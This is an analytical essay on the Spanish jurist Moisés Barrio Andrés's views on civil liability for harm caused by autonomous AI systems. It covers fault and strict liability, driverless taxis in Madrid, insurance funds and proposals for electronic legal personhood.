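# Moisés Barrio Andrés on civil liability for harms caused by AI systems

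## Why does Barrio Andrés think AI strains the ordinary rules of liability?

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment. The cases that matter here mostly involve people with no contract between them, such as a pedestrian and the owner of the machine that hit her. Moisés Barrio Andrés thinks Spain's general rules for such cases work badly once the machine learns from experience and acts with little supervision. He is a legal counsel (*letrado*) at the Council of State, the Spanish government's supreme advisory body, and a professor of digital law. In 2018 he edited *Derecho de los Robots* ("Robot Law"), which Caballero Trenado (2019), in *Reseña*, describes as the first monograph of its kind in Spanish. He has returned to liability several times since, including in two long articles in 2024.

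Barrio Andrés put his view most bluntly in *Robótica, inteligencia artificial y Derecho* (2018), a paper for the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank. He called the traditional paradigms of liability inadequate for systems that modify their own code, reach solutions no human foresaw and suffer a growing number of cyberattacks.

### What a victim has to prove

Under article 1902 of the Civil Code, the general rule in Spain, anyone who harms another by an act or omission, through fault or negligence, must repair the harm. The claimant therefore has to establish the harm, a causal link between it and something the defendant did or failed to do, and fault. Fault does not require malice. Quesada Páez (2026) sets out the classic test in *La atribución de responsabilidad civil por actos de sistemas autónomos*, under which a defendant is at fault if a diligent person in the same position could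 have foreseen and avoided the harm.

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove fault, but something else must justify making this particular defendant pay. For animals, the justification is that the defendant keeps or uses the animal. Article 1905 of the Code makes the keeper pay for what the animal does, except in cases of force majeure or where the victim was to blame. For products, the justification is a defect. The EU's first product liability law was Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), which a 2024 directive replaces. Under the 1985 Directive, the victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect.

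Suppose a delivery robot that plans its own routes knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. She can easily prove the injury. Under article 1902 she must also show that someone's carelessness caused it, and under the 1985 Directive she must show that the robot was defective. Most of Barrio Andrés's argument concerns how hard it is to show either.

### What he counts as a robot

In *Cuestiones actuales del Derecho de los robots*, Barrio Andrés (2024) defines a robot broadly, as any device that can affect the outside world in response to a trigger it detects. This includes a programmable thermostat, a humanoid, an algorithm that trades shares and a system that shoots down missiles. He focuses on machines that behave autonomously and sets the simple devices aside, because he thinks they raise no legal problem of their own. Product safety law covers the thermostat, and the rules on workplace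 safety and liability cover the robot on an assembly line.

His other article of that year, *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica* (Barrio Andrés, 2024), starts from a narrower idea. He defines a robot in the strict sense as a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts physically on the world. This excludes a laptop with a camera, because it never acts physically, and a remote-controlled car, because a human steers it. It would also exclude the share-trading algorithm. But he then broadens the term to include AI systems without a body, because he expects the two technologies to merge, much as the telephone line became one more internet service running through the household router.

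This prediction rests only on an analogy. His better reason for the merger is that many of the same legal problems arise whether or not the system has a body. For liability, then, the label matters less than the properties that cause these problems. He takes three of these properties from Ryan Calo, an American scholar of robot law: embodiment, unpredictability and social impact.

Embodiment means that a robot can physically injure people. Digital law developed around data, where the harm is mainly economic, and it gives internet companies generous exemptions from liability. Under section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, for instance, a social network is not liable for a fraud that one of its users commits. Barrio Andrés argues that such exemptions would not protect the maker of a robotic platform that injures someone. Embodiment therefore removes a protection that software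 firms are used to. It does not by itself make an injured person's claim any harder, since ordinary machines such as lorries and lifts can also cause physical injuries.

Jack Balkin, another American legal scholar, objects that the emphasis on bodies leads lawyers to neglect systems that do harm without having a body. A learning algorithm can lock doors, change the heating in a house, sell securities, defame or defraud. Barrio Andrés accepts the objection and adds the example of avatars in virtual worlds. He therefore cannot base much of his case on embodiment.

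Calo uses the term "social impact" for the way people respond to robots as more than objects. In a series of experiments, the psychologist Peter Kahn found that participants did not think of robots as alive but still attributed mental states to them. Barrio Andrés concludes that companies could use this response to manipulate people. A company could exploit an owner's attachment to a robotic pet to extract payments for upgrades, or have a household robot slip advertising into ordinary conversation. Some of this already breaks specific laws. Where it does not, the person manipulated can sue only if she can show a loss. Barrio Andrés cites a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed compensation for a data protection breach only for proven damage. Social impact therefore strains the requirement of harm. The point is real but modest, and he makes much more of social impact when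 he discusses what legal status robots should have.

### Where the claim runs into trouble

The remaining problem, unpredictability, is the strongest part of the diagnosis. The Elcano paper names three new risks: autonomy (the system takes "decisions" of its own), association (people and advanced systems work closely together) and network (systems operate in tight integration with others in the cloud). Barrio Andrés does not match these risks to the elements of a claim, but they fit quite well.

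Barrio Andrés argues that autonomy weakens fault as a basis for liability. Older machines repeated instructions, whereas advanced systems adapt to circumstances, as their designers intend. One of his examples is AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, which beat champions with moves no human had conceived. He considers due diligence a "profoundly human" concept that does not apply when someone builds a system to be unpredictable. He asks whether it is right to blame the designer for harm caused by behaviour the system learned after it left the factory, since the capacity to learn is usually beneficial and may be necessary for complex tasks. One could blame the operator for poor supervision instead, but such behaviour can appear without warning.

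This argument needs some qualification, because whether harm was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Barrio Andrés discusses a real robot, programmed to place random orders on the dark web, that bought ecstasy pills. Nobody could have predicted that particular purchase, but anybody could have predicted that random orders in such a market would sooner or later include something illegal. He grants that it may sometimes be enough to say that the person running the robot should have foreseen the act and guarded against it. His example concerns criminal law, but the same reasoning applies to civil liability. Even if the delivery company cannot foresee which route its robot will choose on a given morning, it can foresee that a robot choosing its own routes may hit someone, and a court can ask what the company did about that risk.

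So fault-based liability still works in many cases. But if the company tested the robot properly, supervised it sensibly and took every reasonable precaution, and the robot still did something strange, the pedestrian gets no compensation under Article 1902. Quesada Páez likewise notes that the manufacturer, programmer, owner and user may all have acted correctly, and the system may still cause harm through what it has learned or through an interaction nobody planned. Careful people have always caused some accidents for which nobody had to pay, and the worry is that learning systems will cause many more.

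Network risk makes causation harder to prove. Barrio Andrés lists possible defendants including the owner, the user who may have given a bad order, the distributor, the hardware maker, the designer of the operating system and the programmer. Many changes by different teams can combine to cause a bug. Connected machines receive updates without the user's knowledge and constantly exchange data with other machines. Following the philosopher Andreas Matthias and the jurist Erica Palmerini, he adds that a person who contributes one part of such a system often neither controls nor understands the whole. The pedestrian may be sure that the robot hit her but be unable to show whether the cause was the original software, last night's map update or a faulty sensor.

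This difficulty is different from the one about fault. In the map-update case, somebody may well have made a mistake, but the victim cannot find out who. Rules on the burden of proof can ease that problem, for example a rebuttable presumption, under which the court takes a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. They do much less in the careful-company case, where nobody did anything wrong and better evidence would not help. Barrio Andrés mentions presumptions of fault and causation alongside strict liability as tools for the unclear cases, but does not distinguish between the problems they solve.

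Association involves the human supervisor. Because fast machines make mistakes quickly, Barrio Andrés sees good reason for the law to require a "human in the loop" wherever a robot can do significant damage. But he also sees that the supervisor can become what the American anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that deforms to absorb a collision. The person nearest the machine takes the blame, including the legal blame, for events they had no real chance to control. If the designers planned the system badly, the supervisor may never have enough time in a crisis to assess the facts and decide well. Failure is more likely when the monitoring is tedious and repetitive or the workload is heavy, as in his example of a security guard in charge of many surveillance robots.

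Under article 1902, a court might too easily find the guard at fault. She had a duty to watch and failed to act, so the elements of liability appear to be met. A court applying the test properly would ask whether a diligent guard could have avoided the harm. If not, she is not at fault. Elish's warning is therefore mainly about how people apply the rule. It is still a reason to object to any safety scheme that relies on a nominal supervisor, because the scheme provides someone to blame without making an accident less likely.

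### Why strict liability is only part of his answer

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. Barrio Andrés calls it a traditional solution, but one that will probably need "calibraciones" (adjustments) for situations without precedent. He does not list the adjustments there, but his account of causation suggests why he would want some. A victim who no longer has to prove carelessness must still connect her injury to a particular defendant and, under the 1985 Directive, to a particular defect.

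Barrio Andrés also doubts that the 1985 Directive works well in practice. Writing about self-driving cars, he follows the German scholar Martin Ebers, who expects the main burden to fall on the vehicle's keeper, despite the manufacturer's strict liability, because it is difficult to prove fault against manufacturers. He extends this conclusion to most EU countries, including Spain. As worded, the argument is flawed, because the Directive does not require the victim to prove fault. It is stronger if "fault" is replaced with "defect", for reasons he gives when discussing American law. The manufacturer holds all the information about how it designed and built the robot, and a claimant who wants to show that the design was defective will usually have to pay for expensive expert evidence. An injured person with a modest income may therefore be unable to obtain compensation even under a strict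 liability rule.

### Can existing law absorb the problem?

Many Spanish jurists are less worried about this. One of them, José María Gómez-Riesco, wrote the chapter on civil liability in *Derecho de los Robots*, though his views should not be attributed to Barrio Andrés, who edited the book. Caballero Trenado reports that Gómez-Riesco thinks robots will not easily obtain legal personality for now, so one of the existing regimes in the law of damages must cover the harm they cause. According to Consorseguros' *La robótica y el derecho*, a review by an official of Spain's public insurance compensation body, he prefers strict liability in some cases and risk management backed by compulsory insurance in others.

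Barrio Andrés says it has become difficult to determine the circle of people liable for harm caused by AI. He quotes, and dissents from, the majority position that the law of damages "already does adequately" what is needed, using objective attribution (the rules for deciding which causes count in law) and a correct delimitation of that circle. This may be a good argument against making the robot itself a legal person, which is the narrower question the majority was addressing. But it is inadequate as a reply to his diagnosis, because it relies on the step he says has become difficult.

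Zornoza Somolinos (2016), in *La responsabilidad jurídica de los programadores por los daños causados*, applied Spain's traditional rules to autonomous agents and concluded that the programmer alone is liable for harm caused by the agents' autonomous behaviour. A court would then have a defendant, but a programmer who wrote one layer of the system, perhaps competently, would also be liable for harm caused by layers others wrote. Zornoza Somolinos starts from the premise that the Spanish system was not designed for autonomous agents, which is close to Barrio Andrés's own premise.

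Quesada Páez offers the most developed alternative, though she accepts nearly all of Barrio Andrés's diagnosis. She argues that autonomy and opacity undermine every element of article 1902: no individual clearly performed the harmful act, the causal chain becomes a network, and even a diligent expert may be unable to foresee the result. But she rejects both the idea that civil law must break with its own categories to address these problems and general strict liability for the mere use of AI.

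Barrio Andrés has two main tools besides product liability. The first is to measure fault against standards fixed in advance, roughly as courts already judge doctors by the accepted practice of their profession. The EU's AI Act obliges professional users of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, supervise the system and keep records where required. A company that neglected those duties can be at fault even if it could not have predicted the particular accident. The second is to extend article 1905, the rule on animals, by analogy to some autonomous systems. Barrio Andrés argues that the rule exists because nobody can fully control an animal's behaviour, and that the same is true of a system that learns. The victim would prove the harm and its connection with the system's ordinary operation. The party that chose to deploy the system and benefits from it would pay, unless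 it could prove an exception such as force majeure.

The comparison with animals somewhat weakens the claim that unpredictability is new to the law. Dogs have bodies, learn from experience and bite without warning, and Spanish courts do not require the victim to show that the owner foresaw the bite. The comparison is less helpful on causation, because a dog usually has one keeper and does not receive software updates. Quesada Páez deals with this by choosing the defendant according to position, regardless of who wrote the faulty code, which spares the victim an investigation she could not afford. The deployer may have to pay for a supplier's mistake and then recover the money from the supplier. Other writers would put more weight on the manufacturer. *Los nuevos retos de la Unión Europea* calls for a new liability regime for manufacturers of intelligent robots, based on the doctrine of risk.

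It is hard to tell how far Barrio Andrés disagrees with Quesada Páez, because he takes two different positions. In the passage that draws on Matthias and Palmerini, he infers a need to break with existing models and reason along new lines. Earlier in the same article, he wants robot law to adapt the general law and to create new law only as far as necessary. Quesada Páez could easily accept that earlier position. To justify a break with existing models, Barrio Andrés would need to show that rules like article 1905 cannot be extended to learning machines, and he does not argue this in that passage.

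## Who should pay when a self-driving car injures someone?

Barrio Andrés works out his views on liability in most detail for self-driving cars, in *Cuestiones actuales del Derecho de los robots*, because unforeseen behaviour is already a problem there. He fairly clearly regards the manufacturer as the most plausible party to pay when a fully automated car causes an accident, but he is much less confident that existing law produces this result. His doubts are partly misplaced for Spain, whose motor liability statute already protects an injured pedestrian better than he suggests. However, the statute does this by making the driver liable, and a fully automated car may not have a driver.

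### Why the manufacturer?

Barrio Andrés first considers the liability of the people inside the car. On the scale engineers use to grade automation, a level 3 car drives itself but hands control back when it meets something it can't handle. He observes that people are already inattentive at this level. A level 4 car does all the driving within set limits, which may concern road type, traffic, light or weather, as Luis A. explains in *Madrid se prepara para los robotaxis* (2026). Handovers become rarer, so the human is less ready for them. If passengers never have control, Barrio Andrés thinks it would be absurd to hold them liable, because that would make them insurers of accidents the car caused.

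Barrio Andrés uses an idea from economics to decide who should pay. Where nobody meant any harm, liability usually goes to whoever can avoid the accident at the least social cost. Suppose a certain kind of night-time collision would cost €3 million. A developer could prevent these collisions by spending €1 million on extra testing, while taxi companies could prevent them only by keeping their cars off the road after dark, at a loss of €10 million. If the developer has to pay for the collisions, it will do the testing. If the taxi companies have to pay, they will accept the €3 million cost, and the testing may never happen.

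Barrio Andrés concedes that liability could depend on the context. For example, a taxi company might be liable because it freely chose which robot taxi to buy. He still finds it more plausible to hold the manufacturer liable, since it created the hardware, designed or chose the software, and is in the best position to decide how much to spend on testing.

This is a good argument for car design, but the operator controls some precautions. The taxi company decides whether to send cars out in heavy rain, how often to clean the sensors and how many cars one remote supervisor watches. The term "manufacturer" is also ambiguous. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, plans to start in Madrid with Jaguar cars. In a competing project, WeRide supplies the driving technology, Uber the booking platform and Avomo the fleet management. Barrio Andrés's reasons apply to whoever controls the driving software,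 here Waymo or WeRide, rather than to the company that assembled the car.

A court also couldn't sensibly look for the cheapest avoider after every crash, because the victim would have to pay for the same technical inquiry that makes her claim difficult now. The cheapest-avoider argument works better as advice to a legislator choosing a fixed rule in advance.

### Three uncertainties in American law

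Barrio Andrés writes more about the United States than about Europe, partly because EU reform was unfinished at the time. He finds that the outcome of an American claim depends on three unsettled questions.

One question is whether a self-driving car is a product or a service. If someone buys a car with its software included, product liability presumably applies to the whole vehicle. A taxi ride is a service, so the ordinary rules of liability apply. Software that a company sells separately and updates continuously might also be a service. But if a car model can run only one program, a court could treat the car and the program as a single product.

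Even if the car is a product, liability depends largely on the type of defect. When a factory error makes one car deviate from its intended design, the manufacturer and everyone in the chain of sale are strictly liable. Driving software rarely fails in this way, because every copy is the same. The victim will usually have to argue that the design was defective, and the states disagree about liability for design defects.

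Many states adopted a consumer-expectations test, which grew out of the 1965 *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. A court can infer a defect if the product did not perform as ordinary consumers reasonably expect, even if the victim cannot say exactly what went wrong. This would help an injured pedestrian. But the test does not cover technical failures that ordinary consumers have no basis for judging, a limit for which Barrio Andrés cites *Soule v. General Motors*, a 1994 California case. So his second question is whether a self-driving car is an ordinary consumer product. A robot vacuum cleaner clearly is, but he doubts that driving software is one yet.

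The last question is whether the state has adopted the risk-utility test of the third *Restatement*, which requires the victim to show that the risks of the design outweigh its value. In practice, she must present a safer alternative that would have prevented the harm, or made it much less likely, without costing substantially more. For a self-driving taxi, she might have to show that a differently trained system would have braked in time. Many state supreme courts have refused to adopt this test. Critics object that it shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct, which makes supposedly strict liability closely resemble liability for fault.

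### Why the keeper may pay first in Europe

Ebers's prediction that the vehicle's keeper will bear most of the liability does not automatically carry over from Germany to Spain, even if the obstacle to suing manufacturers is proving a defect rather than fault. German road traffic law makes the keeper strictly liable for injuries caused by the vehicle's operation, whoever is driving, so a victim will naturally sue the keeper, which is easier than suing the manufacturer. The Spanish statute makes the driver strictly liable. Barrio Andrés does not discuss that statute here, but he argues, as he did in a 2019 article, *Consideraciones jurídicas acerca del coche autónomo*, that the fault rules of the Civil Code will become uncertain for autonomous vehicles. He says it will not be easy to decide who the "driver" is, or whether that person is responsible when the car itself runs a red light.

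### A driverless taxi in Madrid

A real case may soon arise in Madrid. In October 2026 Luis A. found 36 level 4 taxis with test permits in the traffic authority's register, 16 for Waymo and 20 for the Uber, WeRide and Avomo project. These taxis may not all be driving themselves. Lamor (2026) reports in *Los robotaxis en Madrid, un pulso entre tecnología acelerada y regulación lenta* that in September the Uber project's vans were collecting data with a human driver in an area of about 25 square kilometres. In the last phase of the test programme, a safety operator on board is optional, but the company must have a remote one. The Uber project aims to start commercial service by the end of 2026, and Waymo in 2027.

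General traffic rules have taken longer. A 2021 law gave the government the power to regulate automated vehicles, and in 2024 Barrio Andrés described a draft decree on traffic conditions, permits and registration. As he describes it, the decree would not decide who compensates a victim. The El Español opinion piece *La automatización de los vehículos para el sector del taxi* (2 December 2026) still called for regulation of automated taxis.

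Suppose an empty self-driving taxi fails to stop at a crossing and breaks a pedestrian's leg. A fleet company owns the taxi, and another company developed the driving system.

Under article 1902 of the Civil Code, the pedestrian could sue the fleet company, but she would have to prove that it was careless, for example by sending the taxi out in weather the system could not handle or ignoring a faulty sensor. If the company was not careless, her claim against it fails. She could also sue the developer for carelessness, but she would need evidence of how it built and tested the system.

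The motor liability statute, as amended by *Ley 5/2025, de 24 de julio* (2025), is much better for the injured pedestrian. Article 1 makes the driver liable for personal injury because of the risk that the vehicle creates in traffic. The pedestrian must prove her injury and its connection with the taxi's use in traffic. The driver avoids liability only by proving that the accident was entirely her fault or resulted from force majeure unconnected with the driving or functioning of the vehicle. The statute expressly excludes vehicle defects and failures of parts or mechanisms from force majeure, so the driver cannot avoid liability by proving that the software mistook her for a shadow.

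For personal injury, Barrio Andrés's worry about proving fault is largely irrelevant, but his question about who counts as the driver is a better one. While a specialist sits at the wheel, a court can treat that person as the driver. This comes uncomfortably close to Elish's "moral crumple zone", because an employee becomes strictly liable for a software error, though the compulsory insurance should pay. If nobody is on board, the remote operator might count as the driver, but that is hard to justify if she is watching many taxis and never touched the controls of this one.

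The owner is not automatically liable in the driver's place. Under the original text of the statute, which the BOE published as *Real Decreto Legislativo 8/2004, de 29 de octubre* (2004), an owner who isn't driving is liable for harm caused by the driver if the two have a relationship such as employer and employee. This rule presupposes a driver. The owner must also insure the vehicle, but the insurance covers the liability described in article 1. On a literal reading, if there is no driver, nobody is liable under the statute and the insurer owes nothing.

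A court would have good reasons to reject this reading. The 2004 text based liability on the risk created by "driving", whereas the 2025 text bases it on the risk created by "traffic events", which include any use of a motor vehicle as a means of transport, moving or stationary. Busto Lago (2025), in *La reforma de la responsabilidad civil y seguro en la circulación*, says the new definitions widen the regime's scope. They do not require a human at the controls. A court could therefore treat the company operating the driving system as the driver, which would fit the statute's aim of protecting victims. But article 1 still names the driver, and the new definitions do not specify who that is. The preamble explains the changes by reference to EU insurance law and does not mention automated vehicles, so Parliament has not settled the matter. It could do so by adding one sentence that makes the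 owner or operator liable when no human is driving.

Under the 2025 amendment, authorised tests in restricted areas, or on routes specially set aside for them, are not "traffic events". An insurer might argue that this exception covers a robotaxi trial. The argument looks weak if the taxi was driving in ordinary traffic on an open street, and even an excluded test's organiser must have equivalent insurance.

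The pedestrian could instead sue the manufacturer under the 1985 Directive, but she would have to prove that the taxi was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If the taxi drove through a red light in clear weather, the accident itself is strong evidence that it lacked the safety people can expect. If she stepped out from behind a van and the taxi braked half a second late, she may need an expert to show that a safe system would have done better. She has little reason to take on that burden when she can claim under the motor statute.

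This supports Ebers's prediction about who pays first, at least if a court is willing to find that the car had a driver, but it leaves open who pays in the end. The insurer can try to recover its money from the manufacturer. It is better equipped than the pedestrian to prove a defect because it has experts and may see many similar accidents. If it succeeds, the cost falls on the manufacturer, which Barrio Andrés considers best able to prevent the next accident. If it fails, the fleet company pays through its premiums, and the manufacturer bears the cost only indirectly, when fleets avoid cars that are expensive to insure.

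### Where fault still matters

The Spanish statute treats property damage differently. If the taxi also wrecks a parked motorcycle, the motorcycle's owner must prove fault under article 1902. The same accident can therefore lead to strict liability for the broken leg and fault-based liability for the motorcycle.

Fault also matters for smaller robots. Under the new limits described in Gómez Ligüerre (2025), *El nuevo seguro obligatorio de vehículos personales ligeros*, a motor vehicle must be capable of more than 25 km/h, or weigh more than 25 kg and be capable of more than 14 km/h. A delivery robot that moves at walking pace is too slow to count as one. The new compulsory insurance for electric scooters and similar vehicles does not cover it either, because that insurance applies to vehicles with a place for one person. Someone the robot knocks down still has to rely on article 1902 or prove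 a defect, unless a court extends another rule by analogy. Barrio Andrés's concern about fault applies much better to this case than to the taxi.

### From lawsuits to a fund

Barrio Andrés predicts that liability for traffic accidents will move from fault to strict liability or "risk management", an approach that focuses on the party best able to reduce a risk and deal with its consequences. Spain already applies strict liability to personal injury in traffic accidents. He also expects victims to claim against other parties, including the company that built the car or wrote its software. The Madrid example suggests that automation alone will not bring about this change. Victims will claim from the operator's insurer as long as that is easier, and only a change in the law would give them a reason to pursue the manufacturer.

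He also expects new kinds of insurance. Manufacturers might include cover for passengers with every car they sell, to advertise its safety. That would not cover pedestrians, and Barrio Andrés warns that self-driving cars could prove more likely to hit bystanders than to hurt their own passengers. A general fund would be more useful to bystanders. He approves of the American law professor Michael Froomkin's proposal to pay for such a fund through taxes or insurance premiums on manufacturers, users "or even all of us".

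If everyone pays into a fund, the victim gets her money but the manufacturer has less reason to spend on testing, which undermines the least-cost argument. The fund could avoid this by charging manufacturers according to their accident records. Barrio Andrés does not discuss how to set the contributions.

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two American legal scholars, propose replacing the old liability system for car accidents with administrative compensation, in which a victim typically applies to a public body instead of suing someone for fault or a defect. Barrio Andrés finds their case well argued and wonders whether the solution could extend to accidents with other robots. The pedestrian in Madrid would gain fairly little from it once the law made clear who counts as the driver, because Spain already has compulsory motor insurance, statutory compensation tables and a public body that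 pays when a vehicle has no insurance. A person injured by a delivery robot would gain more, but the scheme would be harder to set up because it would need a way to identify the robots and charge their owners or manufacturers.

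## What does he propose, and do the proposals hold up?

Barrio Andrés makes five proposals for dealing with machines whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. From least to most ambitious, they are a wider product liability regime, black-box recorders, a public register of robots, insurance for harm to third parties, and legal personhood for the most advanced systems. The first four are sensible but lack detail. Personhood is legally possible, but compulsory insurance and a clear rule about who is liable would do most of what it would do for victims, and more simply. A badly drafted personhood law would also protect manufacturers.

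### Four practical measures

In *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica*, Barrio Andrés argues that, at a minimum, the system of liability for defective products urgently needs to be extended. He has just listed everyone who might be liable, from the owner to the programmer, so he presumably wants to spare victims from having to choose among them. He cites chapter VI of *Internet de las Cosas* (3rd edition, 2022), his book on the internet of things. He does not specify in the article whether the extension should add defendants, cover more kinds of product or make claims easier to prove.

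Any of these could help a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot after a faulty map update. If the robot's manufacturer is liable for updates, for instance, she doesn't need to find out which supplier wrote the faulty one. But if the robot had no defect, she still gets nothing from the manufacturer.

Barrio Andrés considers it essential to fit robots and AI systems with black boxes like those in aircraft, which would store everything the system did and every order it received. After an accident, investigators could then establish what happened and "who, or what" was responsible. These records would help as evidence, but they would be less useful for explaining why a learning system made a mistake. A log might show that a robot installed an update at three in the morning and misread a crossing at nine, but a list of events does not explain what the robot had learned.

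Barrio Andrés doesn't say who besides the manufacturer should have a right to see the log. If only the manufacturer can read it, the recorder strengthens the party that already holds most of the information. A recorder that stores everything would also worsen a privacy problem he raises in *Cuestiones actuales del Derecho de los robots*, where he worries about cleaning robots that record their surroundings and share the data with a company that makes cleaning products.

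Barrio Andrés presents the register and the insurance as additions to personhood, although both would work without it. Under the register, each robot would receive a unique identity when it goes on the market, so that someone knocked down by a delivery robot that drives off could find out whose it is. The register is harder to apply to AI systems without a body, which he also counts as robots. If a company runs ten thousand copies of one program and deletes half of them an hour later, it isn't obvious how many robots there are to register.

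Insurance protects the victim when the person liable cannot pay. Barrio Andrés doesn't say how to fund it, but he points out that choosing a funding mechanism means choosing who bears the cost of the harm. He is right, and the point also applies to personhood. Insurance also depends on a rule of liability because, as the driverless taxi in Madrid showed, an insurer may owe nothing if the law holds nobody liable. Castilla Barea sets out such a rule in *Conclusiones del Proyecto DERPRIA*, the findings of a University of Cádiz research project. The project favours strict liability backed by compulsory insurance for certain AI systems, above all high-risk ones.

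### How an electronic person would pay

An electronic person is a robot that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, much as it treats a company. Barrio Andrés wants the most advanced systems to have at least obligations and some kind of legal personality. He would also consider letting them enter into legal relations, appear in court as parties and hold rights, mainly over property. He would apply the idea to robots with bodies, autonomous software, and acts that a human and a machine carry out together. He says he does not want robots to have the same rights as humans.

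Spanish law already has a template in Article 38 of the Civil Code, which lets legal persons own property, take on obligations and bring legal actions. In *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial*, Pérez Escolar (2025), who teaches at the University of Valladolid, writes that the main benefit of legal personality is a separate pool of assets available to meet the entity's debts. Pérez Escolar opposes extending legal personality to AI.

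Suppose the delivery robot is an electronic person. It has a number in the register, an insurance policy and a bank account into which the delivery company pays part of each fee. The injured pedestrian sues the robot by its number, and a human representative instructs a lawyer to defend it. The court awards her €600,000. The insurer pays up to the policy limit of €400,000, the account holds €50,000, and €150,000 remains unpaid.

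Barrio Andrés specifies only the register and the insurance. The account and the representative are one way to fill in the rest, although he mentions that New Zealand appointed representatives for a river it had given legal personality. Whatever the details, the robot's money has to come from the people and companies that make, own or use it.

The pedestrian also needs a legal reason why the robot should pay. Under article 1902 she would have to show that the robot was at fault, and Barrio Andrés regards due diligence as a "profoundly human" concept. Making the robot a legal person would give her a defendant, but she would still need a strict liability rule to win, and Parliament could apply the same rule to the delivery company.

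### What the European Parliament suggested

The idea of electronic personhood entered EU politics through the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. In his Elcano paper of September 2018, Barrio Andrés listed it among the resolution's main lines of work for legislators, alongside a European robotics agency, a register of intelligent robots and new liability rules. He did not argue for it there, but he did in another 2018 article, *Hacia una personalidad electrónica para los robots*, which Pérez Escolar groups with proposals for a third category between human beings and existing legal persons. In 2024 he was still defending the idea and describing it as Parliament's proposal.

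That description is too generous. Pérez Escolar shows from the text that the resolution required responsibility to lie with a human and not a robot, at least for now. Parliament focused mainly on compulsory insurance, with a fund for cases that insurance does not cover. It listed electronic personhood only afterwards, as a long-term possibility among the solutions to study. Its final recommendations to the Commission repeated the insurance and fund proposals but omitted personhood.

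In October 2020 Parliament went further and declared it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality, reasoning that the harm they cause almost always results from someone having built, deployed or interfered with them. Barrio Andrés does not mention this reversal in *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica*. It doesn't refute his proposal, but he can no longer cite Parliament in its favour.

### Companies and a lagoon

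His main argument is an analogy with companies. In *Cuestiones actuales*, he writes that the law treats a company as a person because the fiction is useful, though nobody seriously believes that a company is alive. In the other article, he adds that the idea of a legal person also met strong resistance at first and later became normal everywhere. He cites the jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that even a natural person is, in law, only a bundle of rights and duties.

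This is a good argument that the law *could* recognise electronic persons. Castilla Barea largely agrees. She thinks the existing concept of personality is flexible enough to cover AI systems if that ever became necessary, but she sees no need for it now. The company analogy doesn't establish a need either. Companies let many people pool their money for a venture that none of them could undertake alone, whereas a delivery company can already buy a robot without any new legal person.

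The second analogy is with the Mar Menor, a coastal lagoon that Spain made a legal person by statute in 2022. It helps Barrio Andrés against one of Pérez Escolar's objections, that an AI system fits none of the types of legal person in Spanish law. Pérez Escolar argues that an AI system could only be a foundation, because it is a thing and has no members, and that the Constitution reserves foundations for purposes of general interest. Guillermo Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla, another Spanish jurist, has proposed a "robotic foundation" that would serve the general interest by ensuring that there are assets to compensate victims. Pérez Escolar replies that almost anything would then qualify as a general interest.

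She is probably right about foundations, but the lagoon didn't fit any existing type either. Parliament made it a legal person anyway, and the Constitutional Court upheld the statute in November 2024, with five judges dissenting. The Court held that lawmakers may choose how to protect the environment, and that this tool was as suitable, or unsuitable, as others. The Court relied on the constitutional provision on the environment, so the ruling would not automatically cover robots. Still, the ruling makes it hard to argue that a new kind of legal person is impossible merely because it is new.

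The lagoon example gives us almost no evidence about whether an electronic person would pay the compensation it owed. Spain gave the lagoon rights so that people could defend it against those who damage it, whereas Barrio Andrés wants robots to be persons mainly so that they can compensate anyone they harm.

Barrio Andrés's other comparisons are worse. He argues that legal status varies with time and culture, citing slavery, the restrictions on married women in Spain until 1975 and the treatment of homosexual people in some countries. Those laws denied human beings rights they were owed. If an electronic person is only a useful fiction, a robot is owed nothing, and the examples make his modest proposal look like the campaign for robot rights that he says it is not.

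They also partly support Pérez Escolar, who fears that personhood for AI would blur the line between people and machines. She notes that Spanish companies can commit crimes and that in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights recognised a hospital's interest in its reputation. She thinks robots might acquire similar rights and duties if they became legal persons. But she accepts that the law decides which rights and duties each kind of legal person can have, so a statute could let robots own property, owe debts and take part in lawsuits, and nothing more. Her worry is a good reason to draft the statute that narrowly.

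### What would personhood add to insurance?

Most lawyers who have considered the question think a robot is only an object. Barrio Andrés reports that in 2018 more than two hundred signatories wrote to the European Commission to oppose electronic personhood. He describes himself as one of the few authors who disagree.

The majority can still be right to reject personhood even if it is too confident that the law of damages already suffices. If Parliament made the operator of every registered robot strictly liable and required insurance, the pedestrian would know whom to sue, would not have to prove carelessness and would be paid, at least up to the policy limit, even if the operator was insolvent. In the example above, making the robot a person adds only the €50,000 in its account. Parliament could add the same amount by raising the compulsory cover from €400,000 to €450,000.

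Personhood might be more useful where there is no operator. Barrio Andrés mentions two American scholars, Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki, who have studied whether an AI system could own itself. If a program kept trading after its owner had died, or after the company that owned it had dissolved, a claim against the program's own assets might be the only one available. This is an advantage, but such cases are rare, and a compensation fund for uninsured robots could deal with most of them.

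Barrio Andrés also thinks personhood for robots could help with commercial dealings, taxation and intellectual property. These may turn out to be better reasons for it than compensation, but letting a robot sign contracts doesn't help compensate someone who has been injured.

Treating each robot as a separate debtor creates another problem. Suppose one bad update causes a thousand connected robots to injure people on the same day. The company that issued the update caused the injuries, and its assets would be a better source of compensation than the robots' thousand small accounts.

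### Could it protect the manufacturer?

The most serious objection comes from Pérez Escolar, who argues that personhood would let the party truly responsible escape by shifting liability to the robot. She cites a 2017 opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, which called this an "unacceptable moral hazard". Liability law encourages people to prevent harm as well as making them pay for it, and the Committee feared that the preventive effect would disappear once the robot bore the risk.

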